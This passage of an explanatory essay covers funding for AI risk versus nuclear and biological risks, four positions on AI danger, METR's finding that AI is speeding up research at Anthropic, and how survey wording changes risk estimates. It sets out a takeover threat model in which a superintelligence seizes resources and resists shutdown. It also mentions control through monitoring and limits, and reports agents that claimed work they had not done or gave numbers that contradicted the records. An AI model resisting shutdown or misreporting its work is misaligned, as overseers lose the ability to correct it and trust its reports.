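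Coefficient Giving also had to wait for people it could fund. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a student side project that trained newcomers in AI safety. The project's first full programme had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. The project now runs several programmes a year for about 100 people each, and reports that over 80% of former participants work full-time in AI safety and security. By early 2025, Coefficient Giving's grantmakers thought that better AI models had made practical experiments easier, and that progress depended mainly on money and talent. They raised their spending on technical AI safety from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, spread across more than 200 grants.

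Between 2024 and 2025, Coefficient Giving's AI spending rose by a factor of 2.1 and its biosecurity spending by a factor of 2.2. In 2026 it was also increasing its giving to global health and farm animal welfare. Greater worry about AI alone should have raised AI's share of the money, so a bigger overall budget must explain much of the recent growth in AI spending. Worry about AI could still have contributed to the rise in biosecurity spending, since AI may help people to make pathogens.

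Neglectedness explains the early interest in AI better than it explains the recent growth in funding. American philanthropists spent less than $10 million a year on AI risk in 2014, by Berger's estimate, and one funder alone expected to spend over a hundred times as much in 2026. According to the formula, an extra dollar should now do less than a hundredth as much good as it did then, unless AI has become more important or more tractable. Funders who continue to expand must believe that it has, or that an extra dollar did so much good in 2014 that even a hundredth as much is worth funding.

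Most likely, funders ranked AI first because of their beliefs about it, and the supply of money and people determined when spending could grow. Both may continue to push spending in the same direction. Coefficient Giving expects the AI boom to create new philanthropists, and says its shortage of staff is now the main limit on what it can do. AI companies make that shortage worse by offering some of the same people millions of dollars a year to work on safety for them.

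### Does AI crowd out nuclear and biological work?

Critics of this shift worry that work on AI risk takes money, talent and attention from dangers that already exist. They can point to Coefficient Giving, which normally tries to divide its money so that an extra dollar does equal good in every area. With a fixed budget, a stronger case for spending on AI risk leaves less for everything else.

Philanthropic funding for nuclear issues fell sharply while AI funding grew. *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, a question on a forecasting website, lists $45.9 million in 2016, $83.7 million in 2018 and $27.2 million in 2021. These figures are rough, and the last may have been incomplete because the question dates from about 2022, but the drop is too large for missing data alone to explain.

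The best-documented cause of the decline in nuclear funding is the MacArthur Foundation's withdrawal. The foundation, one of the largest nuclear funders, had worked on international security since 1984. In early 2021 it announced that it would stop funding nuclear work in 2023, according to Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding*. It had aimed to end the production of weapons-usable nuclear material and eliminate the stockpiles by 2025, but the board decided that it no longer had "a line of sight" to this goal, as Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks* reports. The association campaigns for arms control and had received MacArthur grants for years, so it had good reason to regret the decision. The excerpted announcement contains no sign that the foundation preferred AI.

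Some donors who worry about AI have since put money into nuclear security. In 2025 Carnegie Corporation, a long-standing funder of the field, announced a consortium whose core members include Longview Philanthropy and Founders Pledge. Both support AI safety and have close ties to effective altruism. A recent round of grants gave 20 organisations between $300,000 and $800,000 each, with some of the money going to research on how AI affects nuclear risk. These donors are adding far less than the field has lost since 2018.

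Spending on biological risks is evidence against the objection. Coefficient Giving's biosecurity budget grew at least fivefold between 2024 and 2026. Biosecurity researchers whose work is unrelated to AI might still find it harder to get attention.

The evidence that AI crowds out work on other risks is stronger for people than for money. 80,000 Hours said that its withdrawal from other areas would leave them more neglected, and a graduate who takes a job in AI safety can't spend the same years on arms control. But nobody has counted how many of these graduates would otherwise have chosen nuclear or biological work, and some would have gone into fields unrelated to catastrophic risk.

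Even if AI didn't cause the decline in nuclear funding, the decline weakens Berger's reason for passing over nuclear risk. Coefficient Giving's expected AI spending for 2026 is about 37 times as large as all nuclear philanthropy in 2021. If the two risks are equally tractable, the formula favours AI only if solving it would do more than 37 times as much good. In Ord's table, AI is 100 times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe, so on his estimates the next dollar should still go to AI. The tournament's superforecasters thought AI was only about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction, and on their estimates the next dollar would do about seven times as much good if spent on nuclear risk.

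This calculation compares different years and leaves out the large sums that governments spend on nuclear security and AI companies spend on safety. It also doesn't account for the possibility that money may achieve more in one field than in the other. But it shows that funders can no longer dismiss nuclear risk by pointing to how much philanthropists already spend on it. How funders should divide money between the two fields depends on the disputed estimates of AI risk.

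### Whose values set the agenda

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who worked at the Oxford and Cambridge institutes, objected more broadly that one school of thought had too much influence over the study of existential risk. They called it the "techno-utopian approach" and described it as a combination of transhumanism, utilitarianism and the view that the far future matters most. They argued that few people hold all these beliefs, but the field's priorities affect everyone.

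Cremer and Kemp also thought the approach could be dangerous. Someone who believes that trillions of future lives are at stake may accept extreme measures to protect them, such as mass surveillance. They wanted researchers to separate the study of how humanity might die out from the moral question of how bad this would be and from any particular idea of a good future. They called for a more diverse field, better methods from other kinds of risk research, and democratic control over the field's policy proposals.

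The history of the funders supports part of this criticism. Berger observed in 2014 that most people who compared catastrophic risks had connections to effective altruism, as did his own organisation. Coefficient Giving created the prioritisation method, and 80,000 Hours developed it further with staff of the Future of Humanity Institute. The institute also produced some of the best-known arguments about AI risk, and Coefficient Giving became its most important funder. If these groups shared a mistaken assumption, it could have affected the estimates, the method and the grants.

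A few individuals also have a lot of power over how the money is spent. Karnofsky (2016), in *Evolution of my views on potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence*, wrote that Open Philanthropy had deliberately given major weight to the judgement of individual leaders and programme officers. Ten years later, a typical grant needs approval from only one person besides the main investigator, a change made to speed up decisions. Donors other than Good Ventures provided over $200 million of the money the organisation directed in 2025, more than twice as much as the year before but only about a fifth of the total.

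Values can change how funders rank risks as well as how much they spend on them. In one scoring table, 80,000 Hours treats a 0.1% reduction in the risk of extinction as worth about as much as curing cancer, which it scores the same as saving 100 million years of healthy life every year. With eight billion people alive, a 0.1% reduction saves eight million lives on average. If each person has 40 years left, that is 320 million years of life, which a cure for cancer would save in just over three years. The two are therefore roughly equal only if future generations count for a great deal. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that such comparisons are very sensitive to people's values, and invites readers who disagree to use their own measure of importance.

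The superforecasters' figures show how this affects the choice between AI and nuclear war. If extinction matters far more than anything else, AI is about five times as important as nuclear war. If instead only people alive today count, and every catastrophe short of extinction kills exactly 10% of them, the same probabilities give about 44 million expected deaths from AI by 2100 and 37 million from nuclear war, a much smaller gap.

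The main reply to Cremer and Kemp is that people can prioritise AI without holding any of the beliefs they criticise. A 1% chance that AI kills everyone alive would mean 80 million expected deaths, which matters even to people who have never thought about the far future. Concern about AI has also spread well beyond effective altruism, as the survey of 2,778 AI researchers shows. In 2014 Berger hesitated because mainstream computer scientists seemed unworried, and his organisation changed its view after many of them signed the open letter.

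Democratic control might not settle how to rank the risks either. Voters could give too little weight to future generations, who can't vote, and to unfamiliar dangers that have never happened. Berger argued similarly that philanthropists should work on catastrophic risks because governments have little incentive to protect people who can't hold them to account. But this is a stronger reason to speak up for future people than to let a small group decide what they would want. Funders could partly answer the objection without a vote by publishing how their rankings change under different values, which 80,000 Hours' method already allows.

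## The main positions on how dangerous advanced AI is

The disputed estimates depend on arguments about what advanced AI would do and how well people could control it. Some writers think that if anyone builds a superintelligence with present methods, everyone will probably die. Others think the risk is serious but uncertain, and that people can reduce it. A third group expects AI to spread slowly enough for ordinary institutions to govern it. A fourth objects that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI is already causing. These views can overlap, since someone who expects AI to spread slowly may also think talk of extinction is a distraction.

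### Extinction as the likely result

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote the AI chapter in the 2008 collection, is a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In September 2025 he and the institute's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that people who build superhuman AI will lose control of it by default, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). In outline:

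1. Companies are trying to build superintelligence and will probably succeed unless someone stops them.
2. Engineers don't write a modern AI system's goals. They train the system until it behaves well, and it may end up with goals they didn't intend.
3. A superintelligence with such goals would have reason to take resources that people need and to prevent them from switching it off, and it would win.
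4. People can learn from their mistakes only while AI is too weak to take over.

Therefore, if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone will probably die.

Yudkowsky and Soares use evolution to explain why training might produce the wrong goals. Natural selection favoured people who liked sugar, because sugar gave them energy. Their descendants invented sweeteners that taste like sugar but provide almost no energy. Someone who knew only that natural selection favoured people who got enough calories would be unlikely to have predicted this.

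In a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler stresses that the book presents alignment, which means giving an AI the goals its makers intend, as something people could learn to do with enough attempts. With superintelligence, there might be only one attempt.

Their conclusion is about what happens if someone builds superintelligence, whereas P(doom) also depends on whether anyone does. If superintelligence would have a 95% chance of causing extinction, but governments had a 50% chance of preventing anyone from building it, the overall risk would be 47.5%. In *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares complain that a single number hides this difference. One person may give a high figure because they think nothing can prevent a disaster, and another because they think people could prevent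 it but won't. The two authors also deny that Yudkowsky is 99.999% sure of the danger, and call that "an insane degree of confidence".

A review in Lawfare, a law and policy magazine, argues that the book leaves open how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI could overthrow humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. The last question may be the most damaging to the book's argument, because if weaker systems fail in visible but limited ways, researchers could fix the flaws, governments could act, and people would get many attempts after all.

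Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that a fix tested on an AI too weak to take over may fail on one that is strong enough. They also argue in the supplement that even a 5% chance of killing everyone is far more than enough to justify shutting down the whole field. That claim is much easier to defend than the one in the book's title. A critic who shows that extinction is unlikely still has to show that it is very unlikely, or that a shutdown would fail or do more harm than good.

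On this view AI ranks far above every other danger. The tournament's nuclear experts put the chance of extinction from nuclear weapons by 2100 at 0.55%. If superintelligence is 95% likely to kill everyone, AI is the greater extinction risk even if there is only a 1% chance that someone builds it. Yudkowsky wrote in a 2023 essay for *Time* that diplomats should put preventing extinction by AI ahead of preventing a full nuclear exchange.

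### A serious risk that people can reduce

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, chairs an international scientific review of AI safety. Governments requested it at a 2023 summit in Britain, and over 100 experts contributed to the latest edition, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Representatives of 29 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, sat on its advisory panel, but the writers had full control of the content. The review makes no specific policy recommendations, according to the Australian Government's web page about it. It therefore supports the first three steps of the following argument, as Inside Privacy, a legal blog, summarises them, while the fourth comes from Bengio and others who share his outlook:

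1. AI is becoming more capable, and AI agents act with more independence, which makes it harder for people to step in before a failure does harm.
2. No combination of current methods prevents failures entirely.
3. People could lose control of AI that can evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist being shut down. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is.
4. Research and regulation can lower the risk before anyone knows how large it is.

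Therefore, governments and companies should work to reduce the risk now.

Bengio said in 2023 that he put the probability of a catastrophic outcome at about 20%, and that he had been asking people to convince him not to worry. In 2025 he started a non-profit, LawZero, to develop AI that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists other safety research, including better ways to test systems, build them securely and assess the risk of losing control of them.

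People who call the risk serious but uncertain can mean very different things. In quotations collected by Yudkowsky and Soares, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton said in 2024 that his own estimate was above 50%, while Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, accepted a range of 10% to 90% in 2023. These figures are a few years old, and everyone quoted had signed a public warning about extinction, so the figures don't show what AI scientists in general believe.

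Yudkowsky and Soares can object that these people don't act on their own risk estimates. If a 5% risk justifies shutting down AI development, so does a 20% risk. One reply is that a moderate policy may do more good because governments are more likely to adopt it. Suppose the risk is 20%, safety rules would halve it and have an 80% chance of adoption, and a ban would cut it to 2% but has a 10% chance of adoption. On average, campaigning for the rules would lower the risk to 12%, while campaigning for the ban would lower it to 18.2%. The ban would be the better goal if its chance of adoption were above 44%.

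Part of the dispute is therefore about politics. Astral Codex Ten's review of the book describes two camps that each think their own message is more persuasive. The incrementalists want to stay on good terms with universities, companies and governments. MIRI thinks the public is tired of cautious language and might demand action if someone stated the danger plainly.

Hinton, Bengio and hundreds of others signed a one-sentence statement in 2023 saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal ...". Some signatories' own estimates suggest that AI is the greater risk. Bengio put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from AI at 20%, while superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 4%. The two figures are hard to compare, because Bengio didn't define "catastrophic" or give a date. But someone who puts the risk from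 AI at 1% could sign the same statement and consider nuclear war the greater risk.

### A technology that spreads slowly

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They restated their argument later that year in a guide for their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology:

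1. AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when developers build it.
2. Deployment takes a long time because products, habits, organisations and laws have to change, and a better model doesn't remove these obstacles.
3. Many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI itself, so it can't overcome them by improving its own design.
4. People can control AI without first solving the problem of alignment.

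Therefore, society has time to adapt, and governments can treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies.

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal" technology, but they don't think it is harmless or predictable. They expect it to have large effects on work, and they admit that chatbots' effects on some users' mental health took most observers by surprise. They also expect AI to keep improving. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025, some readers took this as support for their essay, but Narayanan and Kapoor disagreed. In their view, neither a weak new model nor a breakthrough should change how people judge their argument, because what matters is how fast AI changes the world outside the laboratory. As an example of how slowly institutions move, they point out that air traffic control still uses mid-20th-century technology, despite the enormous cost of not replacing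 it.

To control an AI without alignment, people would limit what it can reach, monitor what it does and keep the ability to stop it. Banks similarly require two signatures for a large payment so that they don't have to trust every employee. Narayanan and Kapoor think controlling AI this way needs no scientific breakthrough and doesn't seem particularly hard. They note that a reader could accept their account of the economy but reject their account of safety, because the two rest on different arguments.

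Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years, thinks they have neglected recursive self-improvement. In this process, AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does the research faster. An AI company can use a new model in its own laboratory without waiting for hospitals or banks to change their procedures. Slow adoption elsewhere would then give society little protection.

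Narayanan and Kapoor reply that self-improvement wouldn't produce superintelligence, because better technical design can't remove the outside obstacles to building and deploying powerful systems. Their argument is more convincing about AI's economic effects than about its safety. An AI that escaped its developers' control wouldn't have to wait for customers to adopt it, so the case for safety depends mostly on whether the monitoring and limits would work.

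Kapoor and Narayanan have since given self-improvement more attention. Their 2025 essay barely mentioned it, and their guide said the field was nowhere near it. In November 2026 they and the AI researcher Rishi Bommasani started a research organisation, and the first item on its agenda is measuring progress towards self-improvement. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still argue that human and organisational change will set the pace. They want a broad set of defences, with alignment as only one part, and they think the most neglected is resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from shocks. The 2025 essay also warned that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things "much worse" if AI turns out to be normal technology (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). If so, a small chance of extinction isn't enough on its own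 to justify a shutdown, because a shutdown has dangers too.

The AI pioneer Yann LeCun is unworried for different reasons. In 2024 he told *The Wall Street Journal* that fears of AI becoming a threat to humanity were "complete B.S." He argued that language models lack the memory, planning ability and understanding of the physical world that even a cat has, and at the end of 2025 he left Meta to start a company that works on another kind of AI. He also thinks that intelligence doesn't create a desire to dominate, and that engineers can build AI to pursue its goals within fixed limits. The progress of language models has weakened his argument about their shortcomings. His point about domination doesn't depend on those shortcomings, but it doesn't fully answer Yudkowsky and Soares, who argue that an AI would take control because control is useful for reaching its goal, whatever that goal is.

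If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, AI matters more as a risk factor than as a danger of its own. Much of the risk in the AI row of Ord's table would disappear, and some of the rest would move to the engineered pandemics row.

### Attention taken from present harms

In March 2023 the researchers Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues published a critical response to the Future of Life Institute's call for a six-month pause. They argued that the call dwelt on hypothetical dangers and ignored actual ones, such as the exploitation of workers, the mass collection of data without permission, and the growing power of a few companies. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna made a similar case in a 2025 book, *The AI Con*. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

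1. AI is already harming people.
2. Talk of extinction makes AI seem more powerful than it is, which attracts investment and gives AI companies more influence over which dangers people discuss.
3. The public, lawmakers and funders have limited time and money, so attention to extinction leaves less for present harms.

Therefore, talk of extinction makes it harder to deal with harms that are happening now.

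Part of the argument is about motive. A critic in the science magazine Undark wonders why the people who profit from AI lead the warnings about it, or "why Dr. Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork". One suggested answer is that warning about a hypothetical threat requires far less of them than dealing with present harms would.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions the claims that fear of extinction drives investment in AI and that this investment leads people to neglect present harms. ChatGPT may have caused both the fear and the investment, in which case the fear didn't cause the investment. Even if it did, more investment wouldn't necessarily make people neglect present harms. Companies also have their own reason to worry about those harms, which damage their brands.

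The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the distraction claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. Overall, participants were more concerned about present harms than about extinction. In a statement from the University of Zurich, Hoes concluded that discussing long-term risks doesn't automatically take attention away from present problems.

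That is good evidence against a simple version of the claim, in which people have a fixed amount of worry, so reading about one risk leaves them less worried about others. But Gebru and Bender are also concerned with institutions, which have fixed budgets. A parliamentary committee with one free afternoon, for example, has to choose which risk to discuss. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, makes the same distinction, saying that the experiment leaves open whether talk of extinction affects funding, regulation and the choice of experts.

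The two concerns may also be less opposed than the argument assumes. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) treats the political and social harms of existing AI as risk factors for existential catastrophe. If so, a government that reduces these harms would also reduce that risk, whether or not it believes in superintelligence.

People who hold this view put extinction by AI near the bottom of the list of global catastrophic risks, or leave it off. They see a much stronger case for including nuclear weapons, which already exist, and pandemics, which have killed millions. The AI harms that matter most to these critics don't appear in such a ranking, because few of them would come close to killing 10% of humanity.

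### How each side reads METR's finding

On 5 November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published evidence that bears on all four positions. Its researchers spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the results. Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

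The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative, because it could help competitors.

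In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra calls this acceleration the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, argues that doubling the overall pace of progress requires far more than twice as much research work. Progress comes from more computing power and from better methods. If each contributes one unit a year, and the total doubles from two to four while computing power still contributes one, better methods must contribute three. Finding those methods takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If both matter equally and computing power stays the same, tripling the rate of discovery takes nine times as much work, because the rate grows only with the square root of the work. The easiest improvements also run out sooner, so Cotra guesses that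 AI multiplies researchers' work by about ten. Anthropic's employees informally report about 12. If the acceleration feeds on itself, a simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

People who already expect extinction think they are running out of time. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wasn't surprised by the finding. He thinks self-improvement this soon would probably kill everyone, but that people could still stop the companies. The speed matters to Yudkowsky and Soares's argument because it leaves less time to learn from weaker systems.

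METR's other publication that day may be more useful to those who think people can reduce the risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November Anthropic said it had met its threshold for dramatically faster progress due to AI, based on what it expected from future models. People who hold this view want this kind of warning while the danger is still low, although it only helps if someone acts on it.

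Kapoor and colleagues, who also published on 10 November, think AI is improving much faster on tasks whose answers are easy to check than on open-ended ones. When they tested AI agents on open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. Other tests from October support their view. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked AI agents to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper the agents hadn't seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of that method's improvement. In Welleck's *Into the Unknown* (2026), nine agents each wrote 15 follow-ups to scientific papers. None of the 135 results met all the conditions the scientists had set, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they reported work the agents hadn't done or numbers that contradicted the records.

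These results don't contradict METR's, which come mostly from tasks with clear answers. An AI assistant can make researchers much faster without being able to replace them. It is harder to tell whether the acceleration will continue. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, now expects AI to automate AI research considerably sooner, but is only moderately more confident than before that progress would then keep accelerating until it produced superintelligence. For that to happen, each improvement in AI would have to speed up the next, even without more computing power.

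In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist offers a less dramatic explanation for the jump at Anthropic. He or she points out that OpenAI's progress doubled in speed in 2024, when companies began training models to reason at length and AI agents were still too weak to have caused the speedup. Anthropic's progress didn't double in speed until late 2025, so it may have got the same benefit a year later. If so, the gain happens once and doesn't compound. METR partly allows for this, since it thinks factors other than AI assistance probably played a larger role in late 2025. The dispute is about what has kept the pace high since then, and METR's reasons for crediting AI are among the parts that Anthropic removed.

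The finding matters least to those who object to talk of extinction. *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk from later in November by the education writer Audrey Watters (2026), rejects both the predictions of doom and Narayanan and Kapoor's alternative. Watters thinks people who predict doom greatly exaggerate what AI can do, and that calling AI "normal" makes its spread seem like inevitable progress. She would rather ask who has power over the technology and whether people can refuse it. METR's evidence is hard to reconcile with her claim that AI doesn't work as advertised, at least for research at Anthropic. But it doesn't answer her question about power, and that question matters more when a company making faster progress also decides which evidence the public may see.

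## How definitions and question wording change the estimates

One person with consistent beliefs about AI can truthfully put the risk at 20%, 1% or 0.1%, depending on the question. An invented expert might give these answers:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Will AI cause a million deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2030? | 20% |
| Will AI kill more than 10% of humanity by 2030? | 0.1% |
| Will AI kill more than 10% of humanity by 2100? | 3% |
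| Will AI cause human extinction by 2100? | 1% |
| Will AI ever cause extinction or permanent disempowerment? | 8% |
| The same, assuming AI someday outperforms people at every task | 10% |

The answers for 2030 differ by a factor of 200 because a costly disaster is much more likely than the death of 800 million people. Including permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but lose control of their future for good, raises the figure, as does removing the deadline. The 8% and 10% answers are consistent if the expert thinks such AI has an 80% chance of ever existing and that no weaker AI could do the damage, since 10% of 80% is 8%. Researchers have asked real experts a version of each question, so anyone who compares answers across their surveys may see a disagreement where there is none.

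### Figures without a definition

People often state their P(doom), the informal name for the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe, without defining "doom" or giving a date. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists well-known estimates, from 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy to less than 0.01% for Yann LeCun, and notes that "doom" can mean existential catastrophe, extinction or permanent disempowerment. Someone who expects AI to take control but leave most people alive might give 60% for disempowerment and 5% for extinction. Definitions can't explain the whole gap between Yampolskiy and LeCun, because LeCun thinks engineers can keep AI within fixed limits and would presumably give a low figure for disempowerment too.

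Even one person can give different figures. Geoffrey Hinton appears in the list at 10% to 20%, but he said in 2024 that his own estimate was above 50%. A person can honestly give one number based on their own reading of the arguments and a lower one after allowing for colleagues who disagree.

Leaving the date out of a question matters as much as leaving out the definition. Worried and sceptical forecasters differ more than a hundredfold in their estimates for the period to 2100, but they come close to agreeing about the next thousand years.

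### A million deaths or 800 million

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) uses a much lower threshold for catastrophe than the forecasting tournament did. The study, led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. The 272 participants included academics, government policymakers and people who manage AI risk at banks. In late 2025 they estimated how likely each of 24 risks, from loss of privacy to AI-designed weapons, was to cause each of five levels of harm by 2030.

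The top level, "catastrophic", meant for example more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or the worldwide collapse of democracy. On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching it if governments and companies took no extra precautions. These are some of the highest estimates:

| Risk | No extra precautions | Practical, cost-effective precautions |
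|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% | 12% |
| People using AI for weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power and wealth | 18% | 11% |
| AI whose goals conflict with human ones | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition that leads developers to release unsafe AI | 16.6% | 7% |

These figures can't be compared directly with the tournament's, in which superforecasters gave only a 0.01% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030. The tournament's threshold was about 800 million deaths, 800 times as many, and financial losses didn't count. The $100 billion in losses that would qualify here is $12.50 for each person alive, so a worldwide wave of AI-assisted fraud could meet the definition without killing anyone.

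Estimates depend heavily on the severity threshold, even when the same people answer. The LEAP panel's experts gave a median estimate for an AI-caused event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 that was at least twelve times as high as their median for one that kills 10% of humanity.

In the MIT study, Saeri and colleagues use a different threshold from the tournament's and report means rather than medians. They also concede that their examples of catastrophic harm may not be equally bad, since a permanent authoritarian regime might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. Two experts who both answer 15% may therefore have very different disasters in mind.

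The 18 estimates also don't show that at least one catastrophe is almost certain. If the risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one would be 85%, but the risks overlap. The experts didn't estimate the chance of at least one catastrophe, and their separate answers are consistent with any figure from 21.5%, the highest single estimate, to 100%.

### Four versions of one question

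The best test of wording comes from a survey conducted in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers of 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Nearly all of them received one question about the long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. They had to assume that such machines would exist and divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

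Each researcher also received one of three questions, chosen at random, about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species":

| What the researchers estimated | Answers | Median | Share who gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment caused by future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
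| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| Extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |

The researchers received the last three questions at random, so the differences between their answers must come from wording or chance. The 100-year limit lowered the estimates slightly, as it should. But the question about losing control produced the highest median, even though loss of control is only one way AI advances could cause extinction. Naming a specific cause may have made the disaster easier to imagine.

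The doubled median exaggerates this effect. Many people answer such questions in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once slightly more than half of them answer 10% or higher. Here that share rose only from 47% to 51%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The question about high-level machine intelligence had a larger effect on the mean. The mean was 9%, compared with 16.2% for the general question about AI advances, even though assuming that such machines will exist should raise the estimated risk. Both medians were 5%, so the difference comes mainly from people with high estimates. Having to divide 100% among five outcomes probably led some of them to give lower estimates.

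Wording changed the researchers' expected dates much more. They gave a 50% chance that high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, would be feasible by 2047. Others were asked about machines that could do every occupation better and more cheaply, and they gave a 50% chance by 2116, although a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. The difference matters for any forecast about 2100, because such AI would have about half a century to cause a disaster before then if it arrived in 2047, but no time if it arrived in 2116.

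The largest wording effect that Grace and colleagues mention comes from a survey of college graduates by the organisers of the 2022 tournament. Estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million between two versions of a question, with the much lower answers coming from people who had first seen the odds of some very unlikely events. People who rarely use small probabilities may say 5% when they mean something like 0.01%. AI Impacts, the research project that ran the survey of AI researchers, discusses this concern in its *FAQ* on that survey. AI researchers are more used to numbers, and those who had thought more about AI's risks gave higher estimates of extremely bad outcomes. This is some evidence that their answers aren't just the result of inexperience, though it doesn't show that they are accurate.

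Questions about worry measure something different from questions about probability. According to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, only 3% of the researchers in another survey named a threat to human existence from out-of-control AI as their greatest worry. This doesn't contradict a median estimate of 5%, because someone can give extinction a 5% chance and worry more about false information, which they consider almost certain to spread. In the 2023 survey itself, 86% of respondents thought AI-generated falsehoods deserved substantial or extreme concern.

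The 2023 figures are now mostly of historical interest, since the researchers gave them before AI could reason at length or work for hours as an agent. AI Impacts has since published a 2024 edition, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, whose subtitle describes advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The 2023 edition is still useful for studying wording because AI Impacts put several versions of one question to so many people at the same time.

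### Two ways to reach 25%

A clear definition and a date still leave open how much a person knows. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explains the problem with a six-sided die. You have seen three of the faces. One has a star, two are blank, and you know nothing about the other three. There are three reasonable answers to how strongly you should expect a star:

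- 1/6, or 17%, because you know of only one star. Lohn calls this Belief, the strength of the evidence in favour.
- 4/6, or 67%, because four faces could have stars. This is Plausibility, which is whatever remains after you subtract the evidence against.
- 1/3, or 33%, because one of the three faces you have seen has a star. This is an ordinary probability, and it assumes that the hidden faces resemble the visible ones.

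Rolling a die involves chance, but here you also don't know what is on it. Lohn thinks that ignorance of this second sort dominates in forecasts of AI catastrophe. He describes a person's view with three numbers that add up to one: certainty that the catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C, Plausibility is C + I, and probability is C ÷ (C + N). Two experts can then give the same probability for very different reasons:

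| | C | N | I | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert with full knowledge | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Expert in near-total ignorance | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |

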